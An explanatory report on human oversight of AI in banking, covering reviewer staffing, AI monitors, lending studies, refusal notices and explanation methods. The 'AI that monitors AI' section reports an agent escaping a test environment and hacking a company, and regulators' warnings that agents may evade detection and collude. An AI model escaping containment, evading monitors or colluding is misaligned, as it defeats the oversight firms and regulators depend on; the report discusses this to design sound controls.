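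For Mills, the human involved can also be a customer, whereas the FSB is mostly concerned with a firm's staff. When a customer taps "approve" on a transfer that an agent prepared, nobody at the bank has checked it. The bank should not count the customer's approval as its own oversight, especially if its agent recommended the transfer.

AI-in-the-loop, kill switches and contestability are mechanisms that can accompany several of the roles, so they do not fit on the spectrum. The spectrum is useful for describing how much a firm has delegated. The FSB's list is better for designing controls because a firm using it has to consider what happens when the person in the chosen role misses something.

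Whichever form of oversight a bank picks, it must also choose what the person approves. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes the fraud case, in which analysts approve each new detection rule, as the most hands-on of the six forms. That is true of the rules, but no person approves individual payments, so for a customer whose card stops working, the arrangement is much closer to human-on-the-loop.

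### What it would cost to approve everything

The unit of approval matters because it affects how many reviewers a bank needs. In a hypothetical bank, suppose a reviewer needs six minutes for each decision and has 140 working hours a month for reviewing. If the bank makes 10,000 decisions a month, reviewing them all takes 1,000 hours, the work of about seven people. A mid-sized lender could afford that many reviewers for its loan refusals.

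If agents take a million actions a month, the same review takes 100,000 hours and about 700 people. Few firms would adopt agents that needed so many reviewers, and six minutes per action may be too little anyway. Mills cites measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, of the length of software tasks that leading models can complete unaided about half the time. That length, measured by how long the tasks take a person, grew from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. In six minutes, a reviewer can do little more than check that 12 hours' worth of work looks reasonable.

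The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 42% of financial firms had fully deployed AI in software engineering. It reports that the volume and speed of AI-written code are making manual review increasingly ineffective.

However, some actions usually need approval more than others. Suppose 20,000 of the million actions are payments and the rest are searches, comparisons and drafts. Reviewing only the payments would take 2,000 hours, or about 14 people. The bank could reduce this further if employees approved each new supplier account once and the agent could then pay known suppliers up to a fixed amount. Approving 300 new accounts a month would take 30 hours. The FSB's draft suggests similar measures, including human approval or dual authorisation above a certain value and limits on agents' direct access to payment systems.

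Having a person check only selected actions saves a great deal of labour but misses some errors. An approver who checks only new accounts will not notice if the agent pays a genuine supplier twice. The selected checks should cover the actions that the bank cannot undo, and other safeguards have to cover the rest.

### AI that monitors AI

Many regulators and firms look to AI to help supervise other AI when people cannot review every decision. The Asian Banker interprets the June draft as pointing banks towards human-in-command for agents because decision-by-decision review does not scale, with AI systems alerting people when performance slips. The draft is slightly more cautious. It says AI-in-the-loop "may become warranted" as uses multiply, but it keeps human approval for high-risk steps. The final guidance strengthened this point.

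The staffing calculation shows that people cannot check everything, but a second AI might not be able to either.

A person in command of an invoice agent can check a dashboard each morning to see how many payments the agent made, their total value, the monitor's alerts and whether any payment exceeded its limit. The draft recommends recording the agent's reasoning at each decision point, the tools it used and the final outcome, including the agent's own interpretation of success. An employee can use these records to reconstruct how the agent made a suspicious payment.

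The dashboard is much less informative about payments that look normal. If the monitor raises no alerts, the person can't tell from the screen whether the agent made no mistakes or the monitor missed them. The agent's account of its success doesn't help if the agent has misunderstood the task. The person can compare that account with evidence from outside the system, such as complaints from unpaid suppliers and the bank's ledger. Someone who last handled an invoice three years ago may also fail to recognise an unusual one. DIGIT reports that the FSB's final guidance lists workforce deskilling among the risks of AI.

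The most serious objection is that an agent and its monitor can share faults. In another invented example, an agent makes a million changes to customer records a month, all reversible, and 1,000 of the changes are wrong. A monitoring AI flags 10,000 changes for seven reviewers. The monitor caught 90% of errors in tests, so the bank expects it to flag 900 of the 1,000 wrong changes and miss 100.

Now suppose that 400 of the errors come from a type of document that both systems misread, perhaps because they use the same underlying model. The monitor catches none of these and 90% of the other 600, so it flags 540 errors and misses 460. The manager sees 540 confirmed errors, trusts the 90% catch rate and concludes that there were 600 errors, of which 60 escaped. The true number of missed errors is more than seven times as high, and the manager also underestimates how many errors the agent made.

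This possibility matters to financial firms because 63% of them use internal workflows built on external foundation models, which are large general-purpose models adapted to many tasks, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. OpenAI supplied models to 76% of the firms, Google to 57% and Anthropic to 35%. These shares add up to well over 100%, so many firms use more than one supplier and could choose a different one for the monitor. That would reduce some shared faults, though models from different suppliers can still learn similar mistakes from similar training data. Changing the supplier would not help when both models rely on the same faulty information. At the electrician's bank, a monitor from any supplier would have confirmed the refusal if it had used the same incomplete payment record.

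Simple checks outside the agent fail in different ways from an AI monitor. A fixed rule against paying unapproved accounts blocks the payment however persuasive the invoice is, but only if the agent cannot get around the rule. The Express Tribune reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The FSB's draft also warns that agents may find new ways to evade detection and may collude with other agents. A bank should therefore enforce its limits in systems the agent has no permission to change, and give each agent only the access its task requires.

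People can also estimate how many errors the monitor misses by checking some of the changes it did not flag. In the example, the bank could have seven more reviewers examine a random 10,000 of the 990,000 unflagged changes. If the monitor had missed only 60 errors, the sample would contain 0.6 of them on average, and the chance of finding three or more would be about 2%. If it had missed 460, the average would be 4.6 and the chance would be about 84%. One month's sample would therefore probably reveal that something was wrong, and the bank would need 14 reviewers in all instead of 700. This assumes that the reviewers have the original documents and recognise the errors they see. If they see only what the monitor saw, they may miss the same errors.

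The regulators' conclusion is therefore sound for actions that a firm can reverse, as long as people keep sampling the cases in which the monitor found nothing. It is much weaker for irreversible actions, because sampling would reveal mistakes only after the money had gone. A person should approve those actions beforehand, or a fixed limit should cap the loss.

### Roles for five common uses

The table applies this reasoning to loans, fraud, insurance, chat and trading. Several uses need one role for ordinary cases and another for harmful ones. A firm with unusual volumes or customers could reasonably choose differently.

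| AI use | Human role | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Loan refusal | Human-in-the-loop for refusals, with an appeal | A refusal can do serious harm but can usually wait for a reviewer, and seven people can cover 10,000 a month. The applicant may be the only one who knows what the data left out. |
| Fraud blocking | Human-on-the-loop for blocks; people approve new rules | The system must act within seconds. Staff can lift a wrongful block but may not recover a stolen payment, so it makes sense to block first and review quickly. |
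| Insurance claims | Human-in-the-loop for refusals and large payouts; sampling for small payouts | A wrongful refusal can leave a customer without treatment or repairs. An overpayment on a small claim costs the insurer little. |
| Customer chat | Human-on-the-loop, with a person on request and random checks | There are too many replies to approve. Alerts for frustration will miss a customer who calmly accepts a wrong answer, so reviewers must also read ordinary conversations. |
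| Trading | Human-in-command, with fixed limits and a kill switch | Orders move too fast for approval, and a firm usually cannot undo a completed trade. People must cap positions and losses before trading starts. |

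## Making human review of AI decisions effective

A reviewer who sees every loan refusal improves the bank's decisions only by catching the wrong refusals and leaving the right ones alone. The FSB says reviewers need ability, authority and incentive to do this. Reviewers can have all three when the bank sets up the process and lose them within months, even if the bank's procedures stay the same.

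### How reviewers stop intervening

Automation bias makes even competent people worse at spotting errors. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises research from aviation, medicine and the military that attributes the bias to people giving less of their limited attention to what a machine seems to be handling. The book *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 flight study in which people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was there. It also describes an experiment in which people anchored on a score and made decisions no more accurate than before.

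Language models may make this worse, because fluent explanations make advice more credible. A paragraph explaining that the electrician's income is irregular is harder to doubt than a bare score of 14%.

Skill also fades when people stop doing the work. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. The company fully automated its loan decisions from 2021 to mid-2023, then brought people back by hiring new loan officers. These officers added less value when they had little experience of the borrower's industry.

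Fear of blame can discourage reviewers from using their authority to override a model. Suppose a reviewer at a bank overrides the model's refusal of a loan and the borrower defaults. The file shows the reviewer's name next to the model's warning. A reviewer who confirms a wrongful refusal faces no such risk, because the applicant goes elsewhere and the bank never learns whether she would have repaid. Reviewers who are in doubt will therefore confirm the refusal.

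Targets bias staff towards whatever the firm counts. Chen and colleagues found that loan officers contributed less to profit when they had approved fewer loans than their peers, and late on Fridays, when weekly targets fell due. That company counted approvals, so its targets pushed officers to lend. The electrician's bank counts closed files, which encourages reviewers to agree with the model because that is the quickest way to close a file.

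### When review reduces errors

Reviewers can do harm as well as fail to help, since they sometimes override outputs that were correct. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *d* the share of its errors that reviewers catch and correct, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly override. The error rate after review is then

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

where the first part is the errors that reviewers missed and the second is the errors they added.

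If an AI makes 10,000 decisions with *e* = 3%, *d* = 40% and *f* = 2%, it makes 300 errors, of which the reviewers catch 120 and miss 180. They also change 194 of the 9,700 correct outputs to wrong ones. The bank ends up with 374 errors, compared with 300 without review, and at six minutes a case it has paid for 1,000 hours of review.

Review reduces the number of errors only if *ed* is larger than (1 − *e*)*f*, so *d* must exceed (1 − *e*)*f*/*e*. With these figures, reviewers would have to catch about 65% of the AI's errors.

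As an AI becomes more accurate, its reviewers must also be more accurate for their review to reduce total errors. If the AI's error rate falls below about 2% and reviewers still override 2% of its correct outputs, they will add more errors than they remove, even if they catch every AI error. A review process that once reduced a bank's errors can therefore start to increase them if it stays the same while the model improves.

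Counting errors treats them as equally costly, but often they aren't. Suppose a missed error costs $500 and a wrongful override costs $100. Without review, the 300 errors cost $150,000. With review, the 180 missed errors and 194 wrongful overrides cost $109,400, so review saves $40,600 even though the total number of errors rises. At $40 an hour, the reviewers' wages would use up nearly all of that saving.

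### Evidence from lending

Most lending studies report profits or defaults rather than *d* and *f*. They still show whether the gains from good overrides outweigh the losses from bad ones, and the results vary widely.

The least encouraging study comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,411 professionals in Germany and Italy, half in banking and half in human resources. For the bankers' task, members of the public had earlier played a game in which each received a loan of 100 points, turned it into 300 and chose how much to repay. The researchers trained two models to predict repayment, a "generic" one that used gender and nationality and a "fair" one that left them out. Each banker then chose between two borrowers 12 times, with one of the models or with no AI,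 and earned money according to what a chosen borrower had repaid.

Bankers without AI got back 109 points per loan, about the same as if they had picked at random. Bankers with the generic model got 110, but would have got 120 if they had always followed its advice. Those with the fair model got 107 and likewise could have got 115. Across both professions, participants followed even the strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. The potential gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers did not test their models on a separate set of applicants.

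The generic model's grades favoured men and Germans. The researchers had told participants that relying on this model might lead them to discriminate, but participants followed it as readily as the fair one. Their choices kept some of the generic model's bias against women and Italians, even though they lost most of its accuracy.

The Commission has described this result in two ways. In 2024 its EU Policy Lab reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while in 2025 it stressed that they were just as likely to follow an unfair AI as a fair one. The two descriptions are compatible because people relied little on either model, but even weak reliance shifts the overall result when the advice always leans the same way. In a conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul and colleagues diagnose algorithm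 aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

Letting lenders adjust an AI's credit recommendations can reduce defaults. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) describes a field experiment with 428 companies that sell to other businesses on credit and use AI credit scores from the same platform. Half of them, chosen at random, got a slider for adjusting the recommended credit line. Over the next two months, payment defaults fell by 13% more among lenders with the slider than among the others.

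All of that gain came from private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model had little information. The slider made no detectable difference for public companies or for private ones that used social media. It worsened payment performance where many lenders competed for the same customer, perhaps because lenders knowingly took more risk to win sales. The study is short, and Costello sits on the platform's advisory board, but random assignment makes it some of the stronger evidence that human discretion can help.

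*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020) reports an experiment in which 140,000 car-loan applications were randomly assigned to people or to an algorithm. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and defaulted 6.8% less often. The experiment did not test people reviewing an algorithm's decisions, but it shows how much a lender can lose if reviewers override the model too freely.

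Experiments on small personal loans found that people and AI together could outperform either alone under the right conditions. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* (2025) describes one that Tian Lu and Yingjie Zhang ran with a Chinese lender. With about 70 facts on each applicant, loan officers working alone had a default rate of 10.6%, and the AI alone had 5.2%. Officers who had the same facts and also saw the AI's reasons had a rate of 3.1%. *1 + 1 > 2?*, the paper on the experiment, reports that officers did not improve on the AI's results when they had only the extra facts or only the reasons. Default rates cover only the loans a lender approves, so they don't measure how many sound applicants the officers turned away.

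Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, addressed that gap with a similar design. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu explains that collaboration reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing risky approvals. Seeing the AI's reasons barely changed how often evaluators disagreed with it, but it made their disagreements better because they could spot cases where the reasons contradicted each other. Evaluators who disagreed too often made decisions worse. The two papers share two authors and much of their design, so they are weaker support than papers from two independent teams would be.

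Chen and colleagues studied the everyday decisions of loan officers at a Chinese company. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans that officers approved in 2024. On average, the officers' changes lowered profit by about 0.5% of the amount lent, though the median effect was almost zero. Officers improved on the AI's recommendation in 52% of cases. They did better when they drew on information such as family support or the story behind a lawsuit, and worse when they were tired or the case was complex. The researchers had to calculate the profit that the AI would have made alone, since it could not be observed.

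### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the people knew. The Joint Research Centre's bankers saw six facts about each borrower, all of which the generic model also had, and could add only their own preferences. Costello's lenders knew their customers and had information that no credit model had. For example, one borrower had promised to pay eventually because the lender had been "cool enough" to allow 45 days from the start.

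Reviewers can also improve on an AI's predictions without extra knowledge. *Second Opinions* uses data from LendingClub, an American online lender that randomly selects some borrowers for human verification. Reviewers raised interest rates, and their changes predicted defaults beyond what the AI had predicted. The study attributes this to people processing the same information differently, though some increases may simply reflect caution. Cautious reviewers may catch more bad loans but also overcharge more good borrowers, so a lender would have to measure both.

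Whether people follow an AI's advice also depends on the task. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which people chose whom to interview and largely reproduced the bias of a simulated AI. The qualified candidates had equal credentials, so participants had little reason other than the AI's advice to prefer one over another. When people have strong views, as the European bankers did about income and education, they are more likely to ignore the advice.

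Research on language models has also found both kinds of mistake. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which it was difficult to give useful help to human judges checking an AI they knew was usually right. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested language models as the reviewers, in 4,551 judgements on compliance tasks. When the work came with an elaborate record of the steps behind it, some models confidently rejected more correct work, though they did not miss more errors. A bank that tested such a reviewer only on faulty files would see a good *d* but would not see the rise in *f*.

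### Green's objection to oversight rules

Rules that require human review may do harm in settings where reviewers add little. Ben Green made this case in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), after surveying 41 such policies. He argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies require of them. The policies then legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the person who makes the final decision, and they let the agency and the vendor shift blame to that person. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve the system.

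The electrician's bank fits this description. Its model rejects creditworthy applicants, and when someone complains, the bank can truthfully say that an employee reviewed the decision.

In the small-loan experiments and Costello's trial, people improved on good models, so Green's premise that reviewers fail is wrong for at least some kinds of lending. But Green asks for evidence about the particular arrangement, and a bank whose reviewers have four minutes and no extra information can't rely on results from a lender whose officers had 70 facts and the AI's reasons.

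Another reply is that review has purposes besides accuracy. *Better together*, a legal article on oversight under the EU's AI Act, includes accountability and empathy in fairness, along with equal treatment. An applicant may reasonably want someone to hear her out before a bank turns her down, even if that person rarely changes the result. This is a good argument for letting her talk to someone who can change the decision, but it doesn't support using a reviewer who never speaks to her.

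Neither reply rules out Green's remedy. The EU AI Act requires overseers to be competent and well supported, but it doesn't require a bank to show how many errors they catch. Regulators could keep the overseers and add that requirement, provided firms can measure the errors caught.

### Measuring what reviewers catch

A bank cannot work out *d* from its ordinary records, because they do not show the errors that everyone missed, but it can plant errors for reviewers to find. The electrician's bank could take past applicants whose two accounts it has verified, delete one account from each file, let the model mistakenly refuse the application and put the file in a reviewer's queue. Software would intercept the result before it affected anyone. Reviewers should know about the practice, but not which files the bank has altered.

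Suppose the bank plants 200 errors and reviewers catch 120, or 60%. The 95% confidence interval is 0.6 ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 53% to 67%. In the earlier example, review reduced errors only if *d* was above about 65%, so the bank could not tell from this test whether review reduces errors. If reviewers caught 60% of 1,000 planted errors, the interval would narrow to about 57% to 63%, and the bank would know that their catch rate was too low.

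The bank also needs *f*, which is harder to estimate. If reviewers override 20 of 1,000 outputs that the bank knows to be correct, the estimate is 2%, with a range from 1.1% to 2.9%. With an AI error rate of 3%, reviewers would need a *d* of 37% if *f* is at the bottom of that range and 93% if it is at the top. The bank should therefore test its reviewers on many more correct files than faulty ones.

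Planted errors show only how well reviewers catch the kinds of error someone thought to plant. The bank should report results for each kind separately, because reviewers might catch 90% of mistyped incomes and none of the missing accounts, and an average would hide the problem that hurt the electrician. It should also spread the planted files over several months. Adding 200 to a single month's 10,000 cases would raise the share of wrong outputs from 3% to nearly 5%, and reviewers who see more errors may become more alert than usual.

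Many firms will find it easier to report an override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change, but this rate alone doesn't measure whether review reduces errors. The reviewers in the example override 314 of 10,000 outputs, 120 of them errors and 194 correct, which leaves 374 errors, including the 194 they introduced. A better team could also override 314, correcting all 300 errors and wrongly changing 14 correct outputs, which would leave 14 errors. A team that picked 314 outputs at random would leave about 595. All three teams have an override rate of 3.1%. The Chinese company's officers overrode the AI in most of the loans they approved, so they were not rubber-stamping its decisions, but their changes added roughly no value on average.

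The FSB's draft suggests investigating both reviewers who always approve an agent's recommendations and overrides that point to a wider problem with the agent. It is sensible to use the override rate this way, as a reason to look more closely. If supervisors treated a low rate as proof that review had failed, firms would soon set quotas for overrides.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Reviewers who record their own decision before they see the AI's cannot anchor on it. Innovations for Poverty Action describes a trial in which a bank's credit committees evaluated applications knowing that they would then see a computer-generated score. Expecting the score made them 3.9 percentage points more likely to reach a decision, which suggests that they tried harder. But providing the scores did not change the default rate or the average loan size, so the trial offers no evidence of better lending.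 Deciding first also takes longer, and it doesn't help when reviewers have no basis for a decision, like the European bankers who did no better than chance. A bank could require reviewers to decide first on a random tenth of files, then re-examine those where the reviewer and the model disagree.

The small-loan experiments give better support for showing reviewers both the AI's reasons and information to test them against. *Better together* reports an experiment in which the AI favoured men because it relied heavily on spending on online games. Officers who saw this tended to correct for it, but showing them the reasons without the additional information did not help. The electrician's reviewer already has the main reasons for her score, but would also need her bank statements, or at least a warning that the model used data from only one account.

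The FSB's draft recommends rewarding accurate review, which addresses the incentive directly. In July 2024, the Chinese company began explicitly counting the default rate of officers' past loans in their evaluations. Chen and colleagues found that officers then made better use of what they had learned about borrowers, and that personal connections and the Friday rush did less harm. Pressure from lagging behind colleagues did as much harm as before, and complexity and fatigue did more, probably because the new policy demanded more thought. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the company may have contributed.

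A default rate also leaves out the sound applicants whom officers refuse. Judging officers only on loans that aren't repaid encourages them to refuse anyone doubtful. Scoring them on how well they catch planted errors would count both kinds of mistake, as long as the planted errors included wrongful refusals.

Sending people only the uncertain cases saves labour and can turn a harmful review into a useful one. Suppose the 1,000 outputs in which the AI has least confidence contain 150 of its 300 errors. If reviewers see only those outputs, and still catch 40% of errors (*d*) and wrongly override 2% of correct outputs (*f*), they remove 60 errors and add 17, which leaves 257. But hard cases may lead reviewers to override more correct outputs. If *f* rises to 10%, they add 85 errors, and the total rises to 325.

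The evidence on hard cases is mixed. HIIG, a German research institute, concludes from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. Yet the published version of *Rise of the Machines* found that people did as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complex ones. Both findings can hold if cases are hard for different reasons. People struggle to combine dozens of figures, which a model does easily, but they can find information that is missing from the system. A bank should send reviewers the files that lack information, such as those of self-employed applicants with a single linked account. A confidence score would not identify these files, because it can be high even when the record is incomplete.

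None of these lending studies tested a second reviewer, but the formula shows that the rule for combining two reviewers' opinions matters more than simply adding the second reviewer. The table uses the same 10,000 cases, on the assumption that the two reviewers' mistakes are independent.

| Arrangement | Errors caught | Errors added | Final errors | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 300 | 0 |
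| One reviewer for every case | 120 | 194 | 374 | 1,000 |
| One reviewer for the 1,000 least certain cases | 60 | 17 | 257 | 100 |
| Two reviewers, either of whom can override | 192 | 384 | 492 | About 1,970 |
| Two reviewers, who must both agree to override | 48 | 4 | 256 | About 1,030 |

Letting either reviewer override the AI catches the most errors but produces the worst total. Requiring both to agree removes nearly all the wrongful overrides and adds only 31 hours of work, because the second reviewer sees only the 314 cases the first wants to change. If missed errors cost far more than wrongful overrides, the ranking can reverse. For example, a bank trying to stop large fraudulent payments might well let either reviewer block a payment.

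The electrician's bank already has a version of the agreement rule, because a manager must sign every override. The rule works badly there because reviewers must justify each override in writing but don't have to justify agreeing with the AI. The bank could automatically send proposed overrides to the second reviewer, without the first reviewer's opinion, and require nothing more from the first reviewer.

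## What customers, firms and supervisors need to be told

The reviewer needed a warning that the model had data from only one of the electrician's accounts. The electrician, the bank and the bank's supervisor need information too, and a document written for one of them usually doesn't meet the others' needs. The electrician needs reasons she can check and a way to challenge the refusal. The bank needs to understand the model well enough to control it. The supervisor needs evidence to reconstruct the decision months later without relying on the bank's explanation. A two-line letter might be enough for the electrician but would not give the supervisor that evidence, while a technical file would make it hard for her to find the one figure she could have corrected.

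### Refusal notices in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to explain refusals since the 1970s. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, writes the detailed rules, known as Regulation B. According to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2026), a chapter of its examiners' manual, a lender that turns someone down must send an adverse-action notice within 30 days of receiving the completed application. The notice must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023) quotes the regulation's further requirement that reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

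The electrician would get a weaker version of this protection in the US, because her van loan is business credit. If a business has revenue of up to $1 million, the lender can refuse the loan orally and mention the right to ask for reasons only on the application form. She might be refused by phone weeks after she saw that notice.

The CFPB explained what these duties meant for AI in two circulars. The first, described in ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022), told lenders not to use complex algorithms if that left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. The second, in 2023, warned that the checklist in the official sample forms would often not be good enough. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both among the dozens of documents the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025. This removed the agency's interpretation but left the regulation in place, so a lender that sends a vague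 notice because nobody can interpret its model still breaks the rules. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, describes a new circular from May 2026 with the same message as the 2022 one. The two descriptions are so alike that the report of a new circular may be a mistake, and lenders would do better to rely on the regulation itself.

In a larger change that took effect on 21 July 2026, the CFPB removed the "effects test" from Regulation B (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). Under that test, a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking policy that hit a protected group much harder than others. The agency updated its baseline review procedures two days later (Financial Services Perspectives, 2026). Fair-housing groups and two analytics firms are challenging the change in court (National Fair Housing Alliance, *NFHA et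 al v. CFPB et al*, 2026). Refusal notices cannot make up for the lost test, because each applicant sees only the reasons for her own refusal and can't tell from them how the model treats everyone else.

### Explanation and challenge in the EU and Britain

US law entitles the electrician to reasons but does not require the bank to reconsider. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) goes further by restricting decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect a person. When such a decision is allowed, for instance because a contract requires it, the customer can generally give her side, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene.

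Firms used to be able to get round this by splitting the decision between two companies. In the SCHUFA case, a bank refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA would not reveal how it weighted her data, and argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise only the bank would have had a duty to explain the decision, and it lacked the information to do so.

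In February 2025 the court ruled on what an explanation must contain, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the firm had actually used her data to reach the result. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might. If the firm claims a trade secret, it must show the material to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

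Both rulings concern decisions with no real human involvement. Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes based on a high-risk system's output. The customer can ask the firm for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right is limited to systems in the Act's high-risk category, and the rules for that category start to apply to credit scoring in December 2027. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

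Britain replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026, when the relevant part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 came into force. Firms may now automate significant decisions on most legal grounds, though tight limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must give customers information about the decision, let them make representations and challenge it, and provide human intervention on request.

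These safeguards apply when a decision has no "meaningful human involvement". The electrician's bank might argue that they don't apply because it has a human reviewer. That argument ought to fail, because the reviewer has four minutes per file and cannot see the second account. If a regulator accepted it, the bank would gain an exemption by employing someone who cannot correct mistakes, and the electrician would lose her right to a proper challenge.

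### How one refusal can produce different reasons

To write the electrician's notice, the bank has to turn a score of 14% into reasons. A common method, additive attribution, starts from a base score and gives each input positive or negative points, so that the base score and the points add up to the applicant's score.

Suppose the average applicant has a default risk of 9%. The electrician's recorded income adds 4.5 points, her debts add 1.5 and her good payment history subtracts 1. Her risk is therefore 14%, above the bank's limit of 12%, and the notice lists irregular income as the main reason and debt as the second.

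But the bank could have compared her with a different group. The table splits each risk estimate into points for the three inputs and adds the average for applicants who only just got a loan.

| Input | Electrician | All applicants | Her difference | Applicants who just passed | Her difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 7.5 | 3.0 | +4.5 | 6.5 | +1.0 |
| Debt | 4.5 | 3.0 | +1.5 | 2.0 | +2.5 |
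| Payment history | 2.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Default risk (%) | 14.0 | 9.0 | +5.0 | 11.0 | +3.0 |

Applicants who narrowly passed often had irregular incomes too, but they owed less. When the bank compares the electrician with them, her main problem is debt. Her score is still 14% and the bank still refuses her, but if the notice gave only that reason, she would try to pay down a loan and never learn that the bank had missed half her work.

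The official commentary on Regulation B gives both comparisons as examples of acceptable methods. Those examples date from 1982, and the CFPB acknowledged that their fit with current AI models was uncertain, according to Reg Report's *CFPB ponders fit between AI and adverse action notices under ECOA* (2020). A bank should choose its comparison group in advance and record it. Otherwise it could pick whichever reason is least awkward in each case.

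Inputs that move together cause a similar problem. The model might also use the applicant's average bank balance, which tends to rise and fall with income. Past loans may not show which matters more, so two versions of the model can predict equally well while relying on them differently. One version might assign 4.5 points to income and none to the balance, while a retrained version assigns 1.2 to income and 3.3 to the balance. The total is 14% either way, but the retrained version's notice would list a low balance first and debt second, and income might not appear at all.

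Explaining a complex model takes a more elaborate calculation. The best-known technique, SHAP, averages how much adding an input changes the prediction across every possible combination of the other inputs. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), published by the Bank for International Settlements, lists the weaknesses of such techniques. An explanation may misrepresent what the model did, and a small change in the data can produce a very different explanation. There is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct, so a plausible but misleading one is hard to catch.

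An alternative is a counterfactual explanation, which identifies the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. Suppose the electrician's second account receives $1,500 a month, and counting it would lower her risk by 6 points. Her risk needs to fall by 2 points to reach 12%, so about $500 a month more would have been enough. The bank could write that it recorded an income of $2,400 a month from one linked account and would have approved the loan at about $2,900. She would then see that $2,400 was wrong. "Irregular income" alone would not have alerted her to the error, because a self-employed person might well believe it.

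### Whether explanations help people spot errors

The FCA has tested explanations of this kind on the public. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) showed each of 8,860 UK adults five invented credit decisions, of which two were correct and three were wrongful refusals. Participants had to accept or challenge each decision and earned money for correct answers.

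The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four explanations. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, with its sources and the average for past applicants. The second listed only the inputs the algorithm had used, with their importance and the direction of their effect. The third combined features of both, and the fourth added the exact rule behind the decision.

The plain list of data worked best overall, with 82% of judgements correct. The other three explanations scored 3 to 7 points lower, and the one containing the exact rule did worst.

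The results differed sharply by type of error. In one refusal, the algorithm had wrongly recorded a debt collection account against the applicant. With the data list, 92% of people challenged the decision, and showing which inputs mattered raised this by about 2 percentage points. Another refusal relied on a single bad fact and ignored an income of £180,000. It was challenged by 77% of people with the data list, but only 59% of those who also saw the rule. In the last case, the algorithm failed to consider relevant facts, including an income of £280,000. With the data list, 51% challenged the refusal, compared with only 31% of those who also saw the rule.

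Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see the algorithm's logic check whether it followed that logic and stop asking whether the logic makes sense. They did not test this directly, but it fits the results. It also fits the more worrying finding that people given the more detailed explanations felt more confident about challenging mistakes even though they caught fewer. A bank that chose its notice by asking customers how confident they felt would therefore have picked the one that led them to catch fewer mistakes.

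In all four groups, at least 93% of people accepted the correct decisions, so the data list did not make people object to everything. The experiment is less informative about how much having an explanation helps, because every group received one. The algorithm was also a simple decision tree, and the researchers had warned participants that it could make errors. Real applicants receive no such warning and may be too discouraged to look for errors.

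The most relevant result for the electrician is that people are good at finding a false fact when they can compare it with what they know. A notice should therefore include the recorded figures and their sources along with the main reasons. Flaws in the logic are harder for customers to find, but a bank can look for those itself by testing the model on thousands of past loans.

### What a firm needs to know about its model

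A bank needs a broader explanation than a customer does. It has to know which inputs generally affect the model's output most, which kinds of applicant the model is least accurate for, and how the output changes when the inputs change. The electrician's bank alters files to test its reviewers, and it could use the same files to measure how much a score changes when an account is missing.

Firms often only partly understand large neural networks, and some only partly understand most of the systems they use. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, in which half of respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used because it came from outside suppliers. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates told firms not to consider a supplier's model fit for purpose unless they fully understood it. By contrast, American guidance allowed banks to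 rely more on comparison with other models and on sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs and watching the output.

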